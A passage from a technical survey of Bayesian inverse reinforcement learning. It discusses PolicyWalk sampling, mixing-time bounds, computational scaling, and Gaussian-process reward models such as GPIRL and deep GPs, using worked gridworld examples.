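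It can also be hard to tell whether a walk has run for long enough. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built a sampler that sorts demonstrations pooled from several experts into groups and infers a reward for each group. On a 10 × 10 grid with two kinds of expert, a run of 500 sweeps through the data found the two groups and sorted every demonstration correctly. Tests with the same settings but only 300 sweeps ended with three groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath concluded that the walk had settled on an intermediate peak and needed more sweeps to leave it. Someone who did not already know the right number of groups could easily have accepted three as correct.

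### PolicyWalk

The acceptance rule uses the likelihood of the demonstrations under each proposed reward, and computing that likelihood requires the optimal Q-values for that reward. The observer must run a planner to find them, even if the demonstrations cover only a few states, because the Q-values in those states depend on rewards elsewhere. In the corridor, for example, the Q-values at the left end depend on the cheese two cells away.

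Ramachandran and Amir started from GridWalk, a general sampling method that they took from a survey of random walks by Vempala. It restricts the rewards to the points of a grid with spacing δ, so that moving to a neighbouring point changes the reward of one state by δ. (This is a grid in the space of possible rewards, with one dimension for each state, and has nothing to do with the layout of a gridworld.) Used directly, GridWalk would need a complete planning run at every step. Their modified version, PolicyWalk, keeps the optimal policy for the current reward in memory and replans only when that policy stops being optimal:

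1. Pick a random reward R on the grid and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours at random as the proposal R'.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new reward R'.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses, run policy iteration for R', starting from π, to get the new optimal policy. Otherwise, keep π.
5. Accept or reject R', together with its policy, by the Metropolis rule. Then return to step 2.

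Step 3 takes less computation than planning because the values under a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards, (I − γT^π)⁻¹R. If the inverse matrix is in memory, changing one state's reward by δ changes the values by δ times that state's column of the matrix. The test in step 4 is exact because a policy is optimal if and only if no action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy chooses. When π passes, its Q-values are the optimal Q-values for R', and the likelihood can be computed from them without further planning. When π fails, the new optimal policy usually differs from π in only a few states, and a few rounds of policy iteration are enough to find it.

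In the mouse's corridor, suppose that δ is 0.1, the current rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the policy is always to step right. If the proposal raises the middle cell's reward to 0.1, stepping right is still best everywhere, so PolicyWalk does not replan. Now suppose that the walk has reached rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1. For a mouse in the left cell, staying there and leaving for the cheese are both worth 9. A proposal to raise the left cell's reward to 1 makes staying better. PolicyWalk detects this and reruns policy iteration, which changes the action in that cell.

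Skipping this replanning would give the wrong answer. Suppose the observer has seen the mouse step right from the left cell once, β is 1 and the prior is uniform. If the left cell's reward is 0.9, the probability of that step is 0.5. If the reward is 1, stepping right is worth 9.1 and staying is worth 10, so the probability is 0.289. The walk should therefore accept a move from 0.9 to 1 with probability 0.289/0.5 ≈ 0.58. Under the old policy, a mouse that stayed for one turn would leave on the next, so staying would be valued at only 9.19. The walk would then accept the move with probability 0.96, because the mouse's departure would count as very weak evidence against a high reward in the left cell.

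PolicyWalk saves some computation, but at every step it still has to compute Q-values for all states, not only those in the demonstrations, because the old policy might have stopped being optimal at any of them. It also requires known transition probabilities and few enough states to store a matrix with a row and a column for each.

### The rapid-mixing theorem

The computing time also depends on how many steps the walk needs. A walk has mixed once the distribution of its position is within some small error ε of the target, and it mixes rapidly if the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Proofs of rapid mixing are rare, but Ramachandran and Amir gave one for the uniform prior. They state that if no reward exceeds a constant divided by the number of states N, PolicyWalk needs on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps.

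The proof uses a lemma by Applegate and Kannan from 1991. It concerns a density on a cube, here the set of rewards between −R_max and R_max, and it depends on two properties of the density's logarithm, f. The first is its steepness L, meaning that f changes by at most Lx when no reward changes by more than x. The second is the depth c of its dips. On a straight line between two points, f may fall at most c below the values obtained by interpolating between the end points. (The 2007 paper calls these constants α and β, but β here is always the rationality coefficient.) If c is 0, the density is log-concave. It then has a single hill with no valleys, which is the easiest shape for a random walk to explore. The number of steps is at most of the order of

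N² R_max² L² e^(2c) log(1/ε)

Both constants can be worked out for the posterior. The proof uses the likelihood without the sum over actions, so f is β times the sum of the Q-values of the m demonstrated actions, apart from a constant. If no reward exceeds R_max, no Q-value exceeds R_max/(1 − γ), just as a reward of 1 per step added up to 10 in the corridor. The highest and lowest possible values of f therefore differ by at most 2βmR_max/(1 − γ). A dip cannot be deeper than the whole range of the function, so

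c = 2βmR_max / (1 − γ)

is a safe choice. Changing the rewards by at most x changes each Q-value by at most x/(1 − γ), which gives L = βm/(1 − γ). The product R_max L is then c/2, and the bound simplifies to

N² (c²/4) e^(2c) log(1/ε)

Ramachandran and Amir's proof implicitly assumes as many demonstrations as states, so m = N. If R_max is 1/N, the two factors of N cancel and c = 2β/(1 − γ), which does not depend on the size of the problem. This leaves a constant times N² log(1/ε), as the theorem states. Using the normalised likelihood at most doubles L and c, so the conclusion still holds.

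But the constant is enormous. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, c is 20 and (c²/4)e^(2c) is about 2 × 10¹⁹. For the three cells of the corridor, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, which would take more than 6,000 years at a billion steps per second.

The restriction to small rewards is a deeper problem, because the likelihood depends on the size of the rewards. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses more randomly when its rewards are scaled down. In the two-destination example with β = 2, an expert with rewards (1,0) chooses a with probability 0.88. Dividing the rewards by 1,000 reduces this to 0.5005. An observer who believes that the expert chooses almost at random learns almost nothing from its choices. With 1,000 states, R_max = 1/1,000 and the values of β and γ above, one demonstrated action can change the odds between two rewards by at most about 2%. The posterior therefore hardly differs from the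 uniform prior, which is easy to sample. Ramachandran and Amir write that the restriction "is not really a restriction", because the observer can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing their mean without changing the optimal policy. This is true of the optimal policy, but scaling up the posterior mean does not recover the evidence lost by assuming small rewards.

The observer can restore the evidence by raising β, since the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the rewards. If the rewards are N times smaller, β has to be N times larger. But c depends on the same product, so the two changes cancel there as well, and

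c = 2(Nβ)m(1/N) / (1 − γ) = 2βm / (1 − γ)

This is what c would have been for rewards up to 1 without rescaling. With m = N, the exponential factor e^(2c) becomes e^(4βN/(1−γ)). For β = 1 and γ = 0.9 it is e^(40N), so each additional state multiplies the bound by more than 10¹⁷. If the number of demonstrations stays fixed while the state space grows, c stays fixed too, but each additional demonstration multiplies the bound by the same factor. The theorem therefore guarantees rapid mixing only when the total evidence in the demonstrations is limited, however large the problem is.

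This does not prove that PolicyWalk mixes slowly, because the bound is only an upper limit and the walk may do far better. But the exponential factor is not specific to the 1991 lemma. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) analyses a different walk, Hit-and-Run, which can take long steps along randomly chosen lines, and gives a bound with a factor of e^(6c), where c again measures the departure from log-concavity. Deep valleys in the posterior are another reason to expect slow mixing. If the density between two of the posterior's peaks falls to a thousandth of its height at the peaks, a walk that takes small steps will rarely cross from one to the other.

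In practice, users commonly check for convergence by running several walks and comparing the variation within each walk to the variation between them. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the walks have mixed, but the test cannot detect a peak that none of them has found.

### How the costs multiply

The time needed to sample a posterior is roughly the number of independent samples the observer wants, times the number of steps the walk takes to produce each one, times the time it takes to evaluate one proposed reward. A hundred independent samples may be enough to estimate the mean. The number of steps per sample grows with the number of reward parameters, and the time per evaluation grows with the number of states. When every state has its own reward, there are as many parameters as states, so enlarging the environment increases both the steps per sample and the time per evaluation.

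The table gives an estimate for gridworlds in which each of four actions can lead to five different cells. It assumes a computer that performs a billion operations per second and 100 sweeps of value iteration for every proposal, the number Katupilla and Lakshminath use in their sampler. The number of steps per independent sample comes from the random-walk calculation above, which ignores rejected moves and valleys.

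| Cells | Operations per planning run | Steps per independent sample | Time for 100 independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18,000 | 3,600 | 6 seconds |
| 100 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 13 minutes |
| 10,000 | 20 million | 4 million | 93 days |

The total computation grows with the square of the number of cells. With PolicyWalk's shortcut, most steps take less computation than a full planning run, but the times Bajgar and colleagues measured for it rise at a similar rate, from 0.86 seconds per effective sample with 9 cells to 246 seconds with 144.

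Describing the reward by a few features instead of a separate number for each state reduces the number of parameters. Katupilla and Lakshminath's grid of 100 cells had only 16 feature weights, and their run of 500 sweeps took 134 seconds. Having fewer parameters shortens the walk, but each planning run still has to cover all the states. Using features also rules out any reward they cannot express.

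In larger environments, planning becomes the main obstacle. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks with so many states that only a neural network can represent the Q-values. The standard way to train one, the deep Q-network or DQN, easily takes hours for a single reward, and a sampler would have to repeat the training thousands of times. At three hours per run, 3,000 runs would take just over a year. That estimate assumes the samples are not very correlated. With nine reward parameters and the random walk described above, 100 independent samples would need 360,000 training runs, or about 123 years.

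PolicyWalk's shortcut helps little here, because there is no manageable system of linear equations to solve and no exact way to check that the old policy is still optimal. A DQN is also not guaranteed to converge to the right Q-values, so errors in planning cause errors in the acceptance probabilities. Chan and van der Schaar add that the 2007 mixing bound does not apply when the number of states is infinite. They also point out that, for finite approximations, the bound's N² growth soon makes it useless, even without the exponential factor.

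Adding computers gives only a limited speedup because each step of a walk starts from the result of the previous step. Several walks can run side by side, but each needs its own warm-up. Katupilla and Lakshminath instead divided the demonstrations among parallel workers and merged the results after each sweep. The sampler ran 4.8 times as fast with eight workers as with one, but only 4 times as fast with 16, because coordinating them took longer than the small amount of work each had to do. The accuracy of the grouping, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.80 with one worker to 0.14 with eight and 0.04 with 16. Each worker made random changes to its own copy of the same reward, so the copies diverged and the merging step counted them as different rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath regard this as an engineering problem and propose a central process that makes all the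 changes to the rewards.

### What a point estimate avoids

Non-Bayesian methods can also require repeated planning. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) describes a loop that most IRL algorithms of the time shared. The algorithm solves the planning problem for its current guess at the reward, compares the resulting policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. The number of repetitions has no fixed limit.

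Michini and How timed three inverse reinforcement learning algorithms on a grid of 400 cells with six reward features. The 2007 Bayesian method took 3.27 seconds per iteration, against 1.65 seconds for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 1.16 seconds for a maximum-margin method. It also needed about 100 iterations to reach the policy that the other two found within 20, so it took about 330 seconds in total, compared with at most 33 and 23. The programs were not optimised for speed. The comparison probably understates the computing needed to estimate the full posterior, because Michini and How counted iterations only until the policy stopped getting closer to the demonstrations. 100 correlated samples may be enough to find a good policy but too few to describe the posterior well.

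The extra computation can be enough to make researchers give up on estimating the full posterior. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) presents a method for inferring a reward from the state a person has left an environment in, without a record of the person's actions. The researchers also tried an MCMC version and averaged its samples. In initial experiments it was slower and noisier than their gradient-based point estimate, so they did not test it further.

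*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes the largest published real-world application of IRL, which inferred a point estimate of drivers' preferences from 110 million recorded trips. The MDP had 200 million states, one for each road segment, and the largest reward function had 360 million parameters. Training took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. The learned reward raised the share of driving routes that exactly matched the driver's own by 15.9%, relative to travel times with hand-tuned penalties.

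Barnes and colleagues still had to plan repeatedly. They note that most IRL algorithms solve a reinforcement learning problem at every gradient step, and in their road network each destination is a separate planning problem. In their tests on nine metropolitan areas, one training run took 20,000 to 40,000 steps with eight routes each, or 160,000 to 320,000 planning runs. They reduced the computing each planning run needed. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel, and they merged road segments where the driver has no choice. Because each turn leads to a known road, they could also use a fast shortest-path algorithm for much of the planning. Their method assumes that the driver chooses somewhat randomly over the next few road segments, called the horizon, and then takes the best route. With a horizon of ten segments, it trained 70% faster than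 maximum-entropy IRL and found better routes.

With a horizon of one segment, the same method reduces to the Boltzmann-rational expert model from 2007. Barnes and colleagues also tested this model, but only as a point estimate. In the nine metropolitan areas, its best version predicted 49.9% of driving routes exactly, compared with 50.3% for the best method overall. Something other than the Boltzmann likelihood therefore prevents Bayesian IRL from working on large road networks.

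Gradient-based training uses the results of one planning run to adjust all 360 million parameters at once, and a batch of eight routes is enough for a useful step. PolicyWalk uses a run only to decide whether to change one parameter by a small amount. By the random-walk calculation, it would take 144 billion steps to produce one independent sample of all 360 million parameters. Each step would also require computing the likelihood of the whole data set, because the acceptance rule compares two posteriors given all the demonstrations. On a gridworld with a single goal, one planning run supplies the Q-values for every demonstration, but on the road network it covers only the trips to one destination. Even if an ideal sampler could produce each independent sample with the compute needed to train one model, 100 samples would take 140 GPU-years.

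In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues wrote that work that had scaled IRL to real-world settings, including Google Maps, generally learned only a point estimate. They added that earlier Bayesian methods had mostly been limited to finite sets of states and actions or to continuous spaces with a few dimensions. They treat repeated planning and the poor scaling of MCMC as separate obstacles, since a sampler that no longer needs to plan can still have trouble exploring a space with many dimensions.

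## Gaussian-process rewards

A weighted sum of features keeps the number of reward parameters small, but it cannot express every preference. Suppose a driver enjoys speed except near police cars. The reward is 0 for driving slowly anywhere, 1 for driving fast on an empty road and −1 for driving fast near police. A weighted sum that matches the first two rewards must give speed a weight of 1 and nearby police a weight of 0, so it also gives driving fast near police a reward of 1. Adding a feature for "fast and near police" would solve the problem, but only someone who already knew roughly what the driver wanted would think to add it.

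A Gaussian process removes the need to guess such combinations in advance, because it allows the reward to be almost any smooth function of the features. It can also learn from the demonstrations which features matter.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, define it by one requirement: the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, which is usually zero, and a kernel specify the whole distribution. The kernel k(x,x') is the covariance between the function's values at x and x'. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

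k(x,x') = exp(−½|x − x'|²)

Values at nearby inputs have a covariance of almost 1, while values at distant inputs are nearly independent. Dividing the distance by a constant, the length-scale, changes how far apart two inputs must be before their values can differ much.

Suppose the three cells of the mouse's corridor are one unit apart. Before the observer knows anything, each cell's reward has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.61 between neighbours and 0.14 between the two ends. If the observer then learns the rewards of some cells exactly, the prediction for another cell x* is again Gaussian, with

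mean = k*ᵀK⁻¹f and variance = k(x*,x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*

Here f lists the known rewards, K contains the covariances among the known cells, and k* contains their covariances with x*. If the left cell has reward 0 and the right cell has reward 1, the prediction for the middle cell has mean 0.53 and standard deviation 0.59. If only the right cell's reward is known, the prediction for the left cell has mean 0.14 and standard deviation 0.99. The known reward barely reduces the uncertainty because the two cells are far apart.

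The independent Gaussian prior of 2007 is a GP whose kernel is zero for any two different states. With the squared-exponential kernel, rewards of 1 and 1 in neighbouring cells are about seven times as probable as rewards of 1 and −1. The Ising prior used for a dungeon also favoured similar rewards in neighbouring states.

In reward inference, the kernel usually takes a state's features as input instead of its location. Two stretches of road miles apart then have similar rewards if the car's speed and distance from the police are similar. The inferred reward function also applies to any new environment with the same features.

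### The soft Bellman equation

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced GPIRL, which most later work on GP rewards builds on. Ordinary GP regression fits a function to noisy measurements of it. In GPIRL, the data are an expert's actions rather than measurements of the reward, so the method needs a likelihood that connects the actions to the reward.

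Levine and colleagues took theirs from maximum-entropy IRL. When the environment is deterministic, this model makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. Gleave and Toyer derive the version for random environments, known as maximum causal entropy. In each state, the expert's choice follows these equations:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s' T(s,a,s') V(s')

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

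P(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

The equation for V makes the action probabilities add up to 1. It also replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with a "soft" maximum, which depends on all the actions. If a state has two actions worth 1 each, its soft value is log(e + e) ≈ 1.69. If one of the actions is worth −10 instead, the soft value is barely above 1. Under the 2007 model, the state is worth 1 in both cases.

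This difference matters for the clumsy mouse in the 2007 model, which evaluated a ledge as if it would never slip. A ledge has a lower soft value than a wide path because fewer of the actions there are good. The maximum-entropy expert is the agent that Cao and colleagues studied, with its bonus for random choices given a weight of 1. It has no separate rationality coefficient because the size of the rewards has the same effect.

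Computing the soft values takes the same kind of work as ordinary planning, because value iteration still sweeps over all the states, with a soft maximum in place of the ordinary one. The soft maximum makes the likelihood a smooth function of the rewards, so its gradient can be used to improve all of them at once.

### What GPIRL optimises

GPIRL learns the rewards at a limited number of points in feature space, called inducing points. The vector u holds these rewards, and the GP fills in the reward everywhere else. The kernel is

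k(x,x') = τ² exp( −½ Σ_j Λ_j (x_j − x'_j)² )

where τ² is the overall variance and Λ_j is a weight for feature j. (Levine and colleagues write the variance as β.) The weights decide which features matter. If two states differ by 2 in one feature and agree in the rest, their rewards have a correlation of 0.14 when that feature's weight is 1 and 0.98 when it is 0.01. Driving a weight to zero removes the feature from the reward.

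Let θ stand for τ² and all the weights. GPIRL looks for the most probable combination of u and θ given the demonstrations D:

P(u,θ | D) ∝ [ ∫ P(D | R) P(R | u,θ) dR ] P(u,θ)

The integral averages the likelihood of the demonstrations over every reward function that passes through the values u at the inducing points. The remaining factor is the prior, whose logarithm is

log P(u,θ) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(θ) + constant

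K is now the matrix of covariances among the inducing points. The first term penalises values of u that fit the kernel badly, such as very different rewards at two similar points. The second term penalises flexible kernels, which spread their probability over many possible functions. Together they favour a simple reward unless a complicated one is needed to explain the demonstrations.

Because u is unknown, GPIRL's objective has no upper bound. If every reward shrinks towards zero and the kernel allows less and less variation around zero, −½ log|K| grows without limit while the other terms stay finite. In ordinary regression, the measured data prevent this. To prevent it in GPIRL, Levine and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the positions of the inducing points and chose a prior on θ that penalises kernels under which one inducing value determines another. The prior also encourages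 feature weights of zero.

### The approximation and what it discards

The integral has no closed form, because the likelihood depends on the reward through the soft Bellman equation. Levine and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the GP has no variance once u is known. Every state's reward is then exactly the GP mean:

R = K_R,u K⁻¹ u

where K_R,u contains the covariances between all the states and the inducing points. The objective becomes

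log P(D | R = K_R,u K⁻¹ u) + log P(u,θ)

GPIRL maximises this over u and θ by following its gradient, and returns only the best-fitting reward function. In the corridor, with inducing points at the two ends and u = (0,1), it would give the middle cell a reward of 0.53 and drop the standard deviation of 0.59.

Arora and Doshi describe GPIRL's output as the mean of a Gaussian posterior over possible rewards. That Gaussian is conditional on the best-fitting u rather than on the demonstrations. Including its variance would not give the posterior given the demonstrations, because the variance formula, k(x*,x*) − k*ᵀK⁻¹k*, contains the kernel and the positions of the inducing points but neither u nor the expert's actions. With the kernel fixed, the variance would be the same for one demonstration as for a thousand.

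In the two-destination example, a full posterior always remains uncertain about the overall level of the two rewards. But if A and B are both inducing points, the GP variance at each is exactly zero. This variance measures how far a state is from the inducing points and omits uncertainty about u.

Levine and colleagues left using the variance to future work. They suggested a "conservative" policy that avoids regions where the reward is uncertain, and a training system that requests more expert demonstrations there. Both would help with states unlike any that GPIRL had learned from, but would not reveal an ambiguity in the states the expert visited.

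### The cost of one optimisation step

Each optimisation step needs the inverse of K, and the time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size. GPIRL also needs a soft planning run to evaluate the likelihood. The table gives rough counts for a gridworld of 1,024 cells with four features, five actions and five possible outcomes per action, assuming 100 sweeps of soft value iteration.

| Operations per step | 1,024 inducing points | 100 inducing points |
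|---|---|---|
| Inverting K | 1.07 billion | 1 million |
| Covariances between all states and the inducing points | 4.2 million | 0.4 million |
| Soft planning run | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |

If every state is an inducing point, inverting the matrix takes about 400 times as many operations as planning. Using only 100 inducing points cuts the inversion time by a factor of about 1,000, which makes planning the slowest step. On a grid of a million cells, inversion with 100 inducing points would still take only 1 million operations, but the planning run would take 2.5 billion.

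A small set of inducing points can be enough, because the number required depends on how complicated the reward is. Levine and colleagues give the example of a reward with two constant regions, which two well-placed points can represent. Because an observer does not know where those regions are, GPIRL uses the feature values of every state in the demonstrations and adds random states up to a chosen total. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) stresses that the choice of inducing points affects both computing time and whether the solution can cover the true reward.

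GPIRL adjusts all its parameters after each planning run, as the gradient-based training for Google Maps does. It gains speed by searching for a peak of the posterior instead of sampling from it.

### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues designed a test called objectworld, a grid of 32 × 32 cells with coloured objects scattered at random. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive in cells that are within three steps of an object with outer colour 1 and also within two steps of one with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. Inner colours and any other outer colours do not affect the reward. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead.

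The algorithms received the distance from each cell to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, either as a number or as a set of yes-or-no features. Each demonstration was an eight-step path. To score a learned reward, Levine and colleagues computed its optimal policy and measured how much true reward that policy lost. They did this in the original world and in four new worlds with different object placements, and repeated each test eight times.

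With 16 or more demonstrations (about 128 observed actions in a world of 1,024 cells), GPIRL's rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, this remained true as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, at which point only two of the 24 distances were relevant. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse because its weighted sum of features could not represent the reward. FIRL, an earlier method by the same researchers, builds logical combinations of features and could represent it. But FIRL assumes a perfect expert, so it produced an overcomplicated reward under which even the expert's mistakes were optimal.

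The second test was a simulated three-lane highway. The driver had to go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The features included the driver's speed and lane and the distances to nearby cars, motorcycles, police and civilians. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the original highway but much better on new highways. The other methods had found rewards that explained the demonstrations using the wrong features, and those rewards failed once the traffic changed.

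Demonstrations in one environment cannot settle this kind of ambiguity. GPIRL's advantage came from its prior, which gives higher probability to rewards that depend smoothly on a few features. The true rewards in both tests approximately had this form. To handle the sharp boundaries between regions, Levine and colleagues used a modified kernel that gives a feature high resolution over part of its range and low resolution elsewhere.

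The simulated demonstrations also suited GPIRL because they came from the kind of maximum-entropy expert it assumes. Levine and colleagues repeated the highway test with up to 16 demonstrations from human drivers. GPIRL did about as well as it had with simulated demonstrations, which suggests that its model of mistakes matched the drivers' mistakes reasonably well.

Levine and colleagues acknowledged that they deliberately chose tasks whose rewards are hard to express as a weighted sum of features. They expected maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as their method when features whose weighted sum gives the reward are already known. They also warned that the objective has several peaks, and with the modified kernel they needed random restarts to find a good one consistently.

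*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later compared GPIRL with a new method that also uses kernels, and GPIRL again did better, typically by about 5%. All of these tests scored the policies or the recovered rewards. None could check how well GPIRL estimates the uncertainty in its answer, because it provides no such estimate.

### A convex version with preference graphs

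Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, avoided the problem of multiple peaks. They began with an expert whose entire policy is known and optimal. With a Gaussian prior of mean μ and covariance Σ, the MAP estimate is the reward that minimises

½ (R − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − μ)

subject to the linear inequalities that make every observed action optimal. This is a convex quadratic programme, so it has no local minima to trap the search. Like Ng and Russell's method for a known policy, it needs no planning.

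The result depends heavily on the prior mean μ. If μ is zero, the closest reward that satisfies the inequalities is zero everywhere. Requiring the expert's actions to be strictly better rules out zero, but rewards arbitrarily close to it still qualify. If some observed action is suboptimal under μ, the closest acceptable reward is on the boundary of the region defined by the inequalities, where the expert is indifferent between two actions.

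For experts who make mistakes or whom the observer has seen in only some states, Qiao and Beling use a GP and a preference graph. The graph for a state has an arrow from each action the expert chose there to each action it did not choose. The probability of an arrow from a to b is

Φ( (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and σ sets how noisy the preferences are. If the Q-values differ by 1, the probability is 0.76 with σ = 1 and 0.92 with σ = 0.5. When an expert has chosen two different actions in the same state, the graph links them as equals, and the likelihood falls as their Q-values move apart.

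Finding the most probable reward is still a convex problem. Qiao and Beling assume that the expert will continue to follow the observed actions, which makes the Q-values linear functions of the reward. Unlike GPIRL, their method doesn't have to replan whenever the reward changes. However, it treats the observed choices as the expert's optimal policy when it computes future value, even though the likelihood allows for mistakes. It also uses transition probabilities only among the observed states, so it can miss the value of other states the expert might visit next.

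The method provides a variance for the reward in a new state. With the kernel parameters fixed, that variance depends on the states the observer saw and on an overall noise level, but not on the actions the expert chose in those states. It therefore has much the same limitation as the variance that GPIRL discards.

In gridworld tests, Qiao and Beling counted how often an apprentice reached the expert's goal from new starting points. Their GP method succeeded more often than Ng and Russell's algorithm, especially with few demonstrations. On a grid of 900 cells, reinforcement learning took 35 seconds to find a policy for the GP's reward and 75 seconds for Ng and Russell's. Qiao and Beling suspect that their rewards acted as shaped rewards, which guide a learner towards the goal.

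They also tested an underpowered car that must back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. The observer saw the expert in only half of the states, and the GP predicted rewards for the rest. The resulting policy escaped the valley in about as many steps as the expert's. Qiao and Lin (2021) later developed the same combination of GPs and preference graphs in *Gaussian processes non‐linear inverse reinforcement learning*.

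### A local approximation for continuous tasks

Gridworld methods can list every state, but a robot arm has continuous joint angles and velocities. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10⁴ states for an arm with two joints and 10⁸ for one with four. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) avoided computing a policy over all these states by considering only small changes to the expert's path.

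They assume deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps. If r(a) is the total reward for a sequence of actions a, the maximum-entropy probability of that sequence is exp(r(a)) divided by the integral of exp(r(a')) over every possible sequence a'. The integral is the hard part. Levine and Koltun approximate r near the demonstration by a quadratic function, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. If g is the gradient of r at the demonstrated actions and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

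log P(a) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action variables. A reward scores well if the demonstration is near a peak (g is small) and the peak is steep (−H is large).

Suppose the expert makes a single choice that misses the best action by 0.1, and the reward falls by ½h times the square of the error. The log-likelihood is then −0.005h + ½ log h plus a constant, which is highest at h = 100. A flatter reward would make an action this accurate unlikely, and a steeper one would make an error this large unlikely. The expert's precision therefore indicates how much it cares about the action.

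The computing time depends on the length of the demonstrations and the number of action variables, not the number of states. It grows with the cube of the demonstration length, or only linearly if the algorithm also treats the dynamics as linear near the demonstrated path. In Levine and Koltun's tests with robot arms, the time rose slowly as they added joints. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which needed a grid of states, became impractical with more than two joints.

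Levine and Koltun used this likelihood with two kinds of reward function, a linear one (a weighted sum of features) and a GP. On a two-joint arm, only the GP version could learn the reward from the position of the arm's tip alone. When the features could express the reward as a weighted sum, the linear version needed fewer examples.

They also recorded human drivers in a continuous simulator, with sixteen 13-second demonstrations of each driving style. For an aggressive driver, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the human in demonstrations not used for training. The match was worse for a tailgater, at 97.5 km/h against 115.3, though the simulated car still spent most of its time close behind other cars.

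The approximation ignores information about alternatives far from the demonstrated path. It therefore works even when a driver takes every corner perfectly but chooses a bad route, whereas ordinary maximum-entropy IRL can infer the wrong reward from such drives, however many there are. But if the driver chose the route carefully, the approximation can't use that choice to infer the reward. It also requires features that change smoothly, which rules out a sudden penalty for crossing a line.

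The result is again a point estimate of the reward. The Gaussian in the approximation is a distribution over the actions an expert might take under one reward, not over rewards. The GP version sets the reward to the GP mean, as GPIRL does.

### Deep Gaussian processes

A standard kernel works well if states with similar features have similar rewards. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) introduced a test, called binaryworld, in which their rewards can be very different. Every cell of a grid is red or blue, and a cell's features are the colours in the 3 × 3 square centred on it. Its reward is 1 if four of those nine colours are blue, −1 if five are blue and 0 otherwise. Changing one colour can therefore reverse the reward, while two cells whose features differ in eight of the nine colours can have the same reward.

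Wulfmeier and colleagues represented the reward with a neural network, which can learn its own features. Their method performed about as well as the best earlier methods on an existing benchmark and outperformed them on a new one. They argued that networks suit large collections of demonstrations and complex rewards, but a trained network also gives only a point estimate of the reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) instead stacks one GP on another. The first layer turns the original features into new ones, and the second turns those into a reward. In binaryworld, the first layer can place squares with the same number of blue cells close together, so that a simple kernel works in the second layer. In plots of the learned features, states with the same reward formed clusters.

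Jin and colleagues trained both layers together with variational inference, which uses optimisation to fit a simple distribution to a posterior. They gave the first layer's inducing values a Gaussian distribution, so the model represents some uncertainty about the new features. For the reward layer, they kept GPIRL's assumption of zero variance and used a single value at each inducing point. Their program also used point estimates of the new features when predicting rewards in a new environment. The deep GP is therefore more flexible than GPIRL but still returns a single reward function.

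With 128 demonstrations in binaryworld, the deep GP recovered the reward more accurately than GPIRL. The two performed comparably in the world where they were trained, but the deep GP was significantly better in new ones. It also did better in objectworld and on the highway, where its policies were the least likely to speed near police. Inducing points reduce the GP computation from cubic to linear in the number of states, but every update still needs the soft Q-values.

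Experts mostly stay where rewards are high, so their demonstrations contain little information about what to avoid. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2016) therefore added demonstrations of what not to do. They gave each demonstrator a proficiency l between −1 and 1 and multiplied the kernel by cos(π|l − l'|/2), which is 1 for two equally proficient demonstrators and −1 for an expert and someone who seeks out everything the expert avoids. On a 16 × 16 objectworld, their method inferred a more accurate reward from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations than GPIRL did from the same number of good ones. The method keeps the zero-variance approximation.

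### Gaussian-process rewards in 2025 and 2026

*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, still presents a GP posterior as the aim of Bayesian IRL. It describes the reward as a GP that the learner observes with Gaussian noise, so the posterior follows directly from the regression formulas. But a learner that observes an expert's actions has no noisy measurements of the reward, and inferring the reward from actions requires planning. For more complicated cases, the review refers to approximations such as MCMC.

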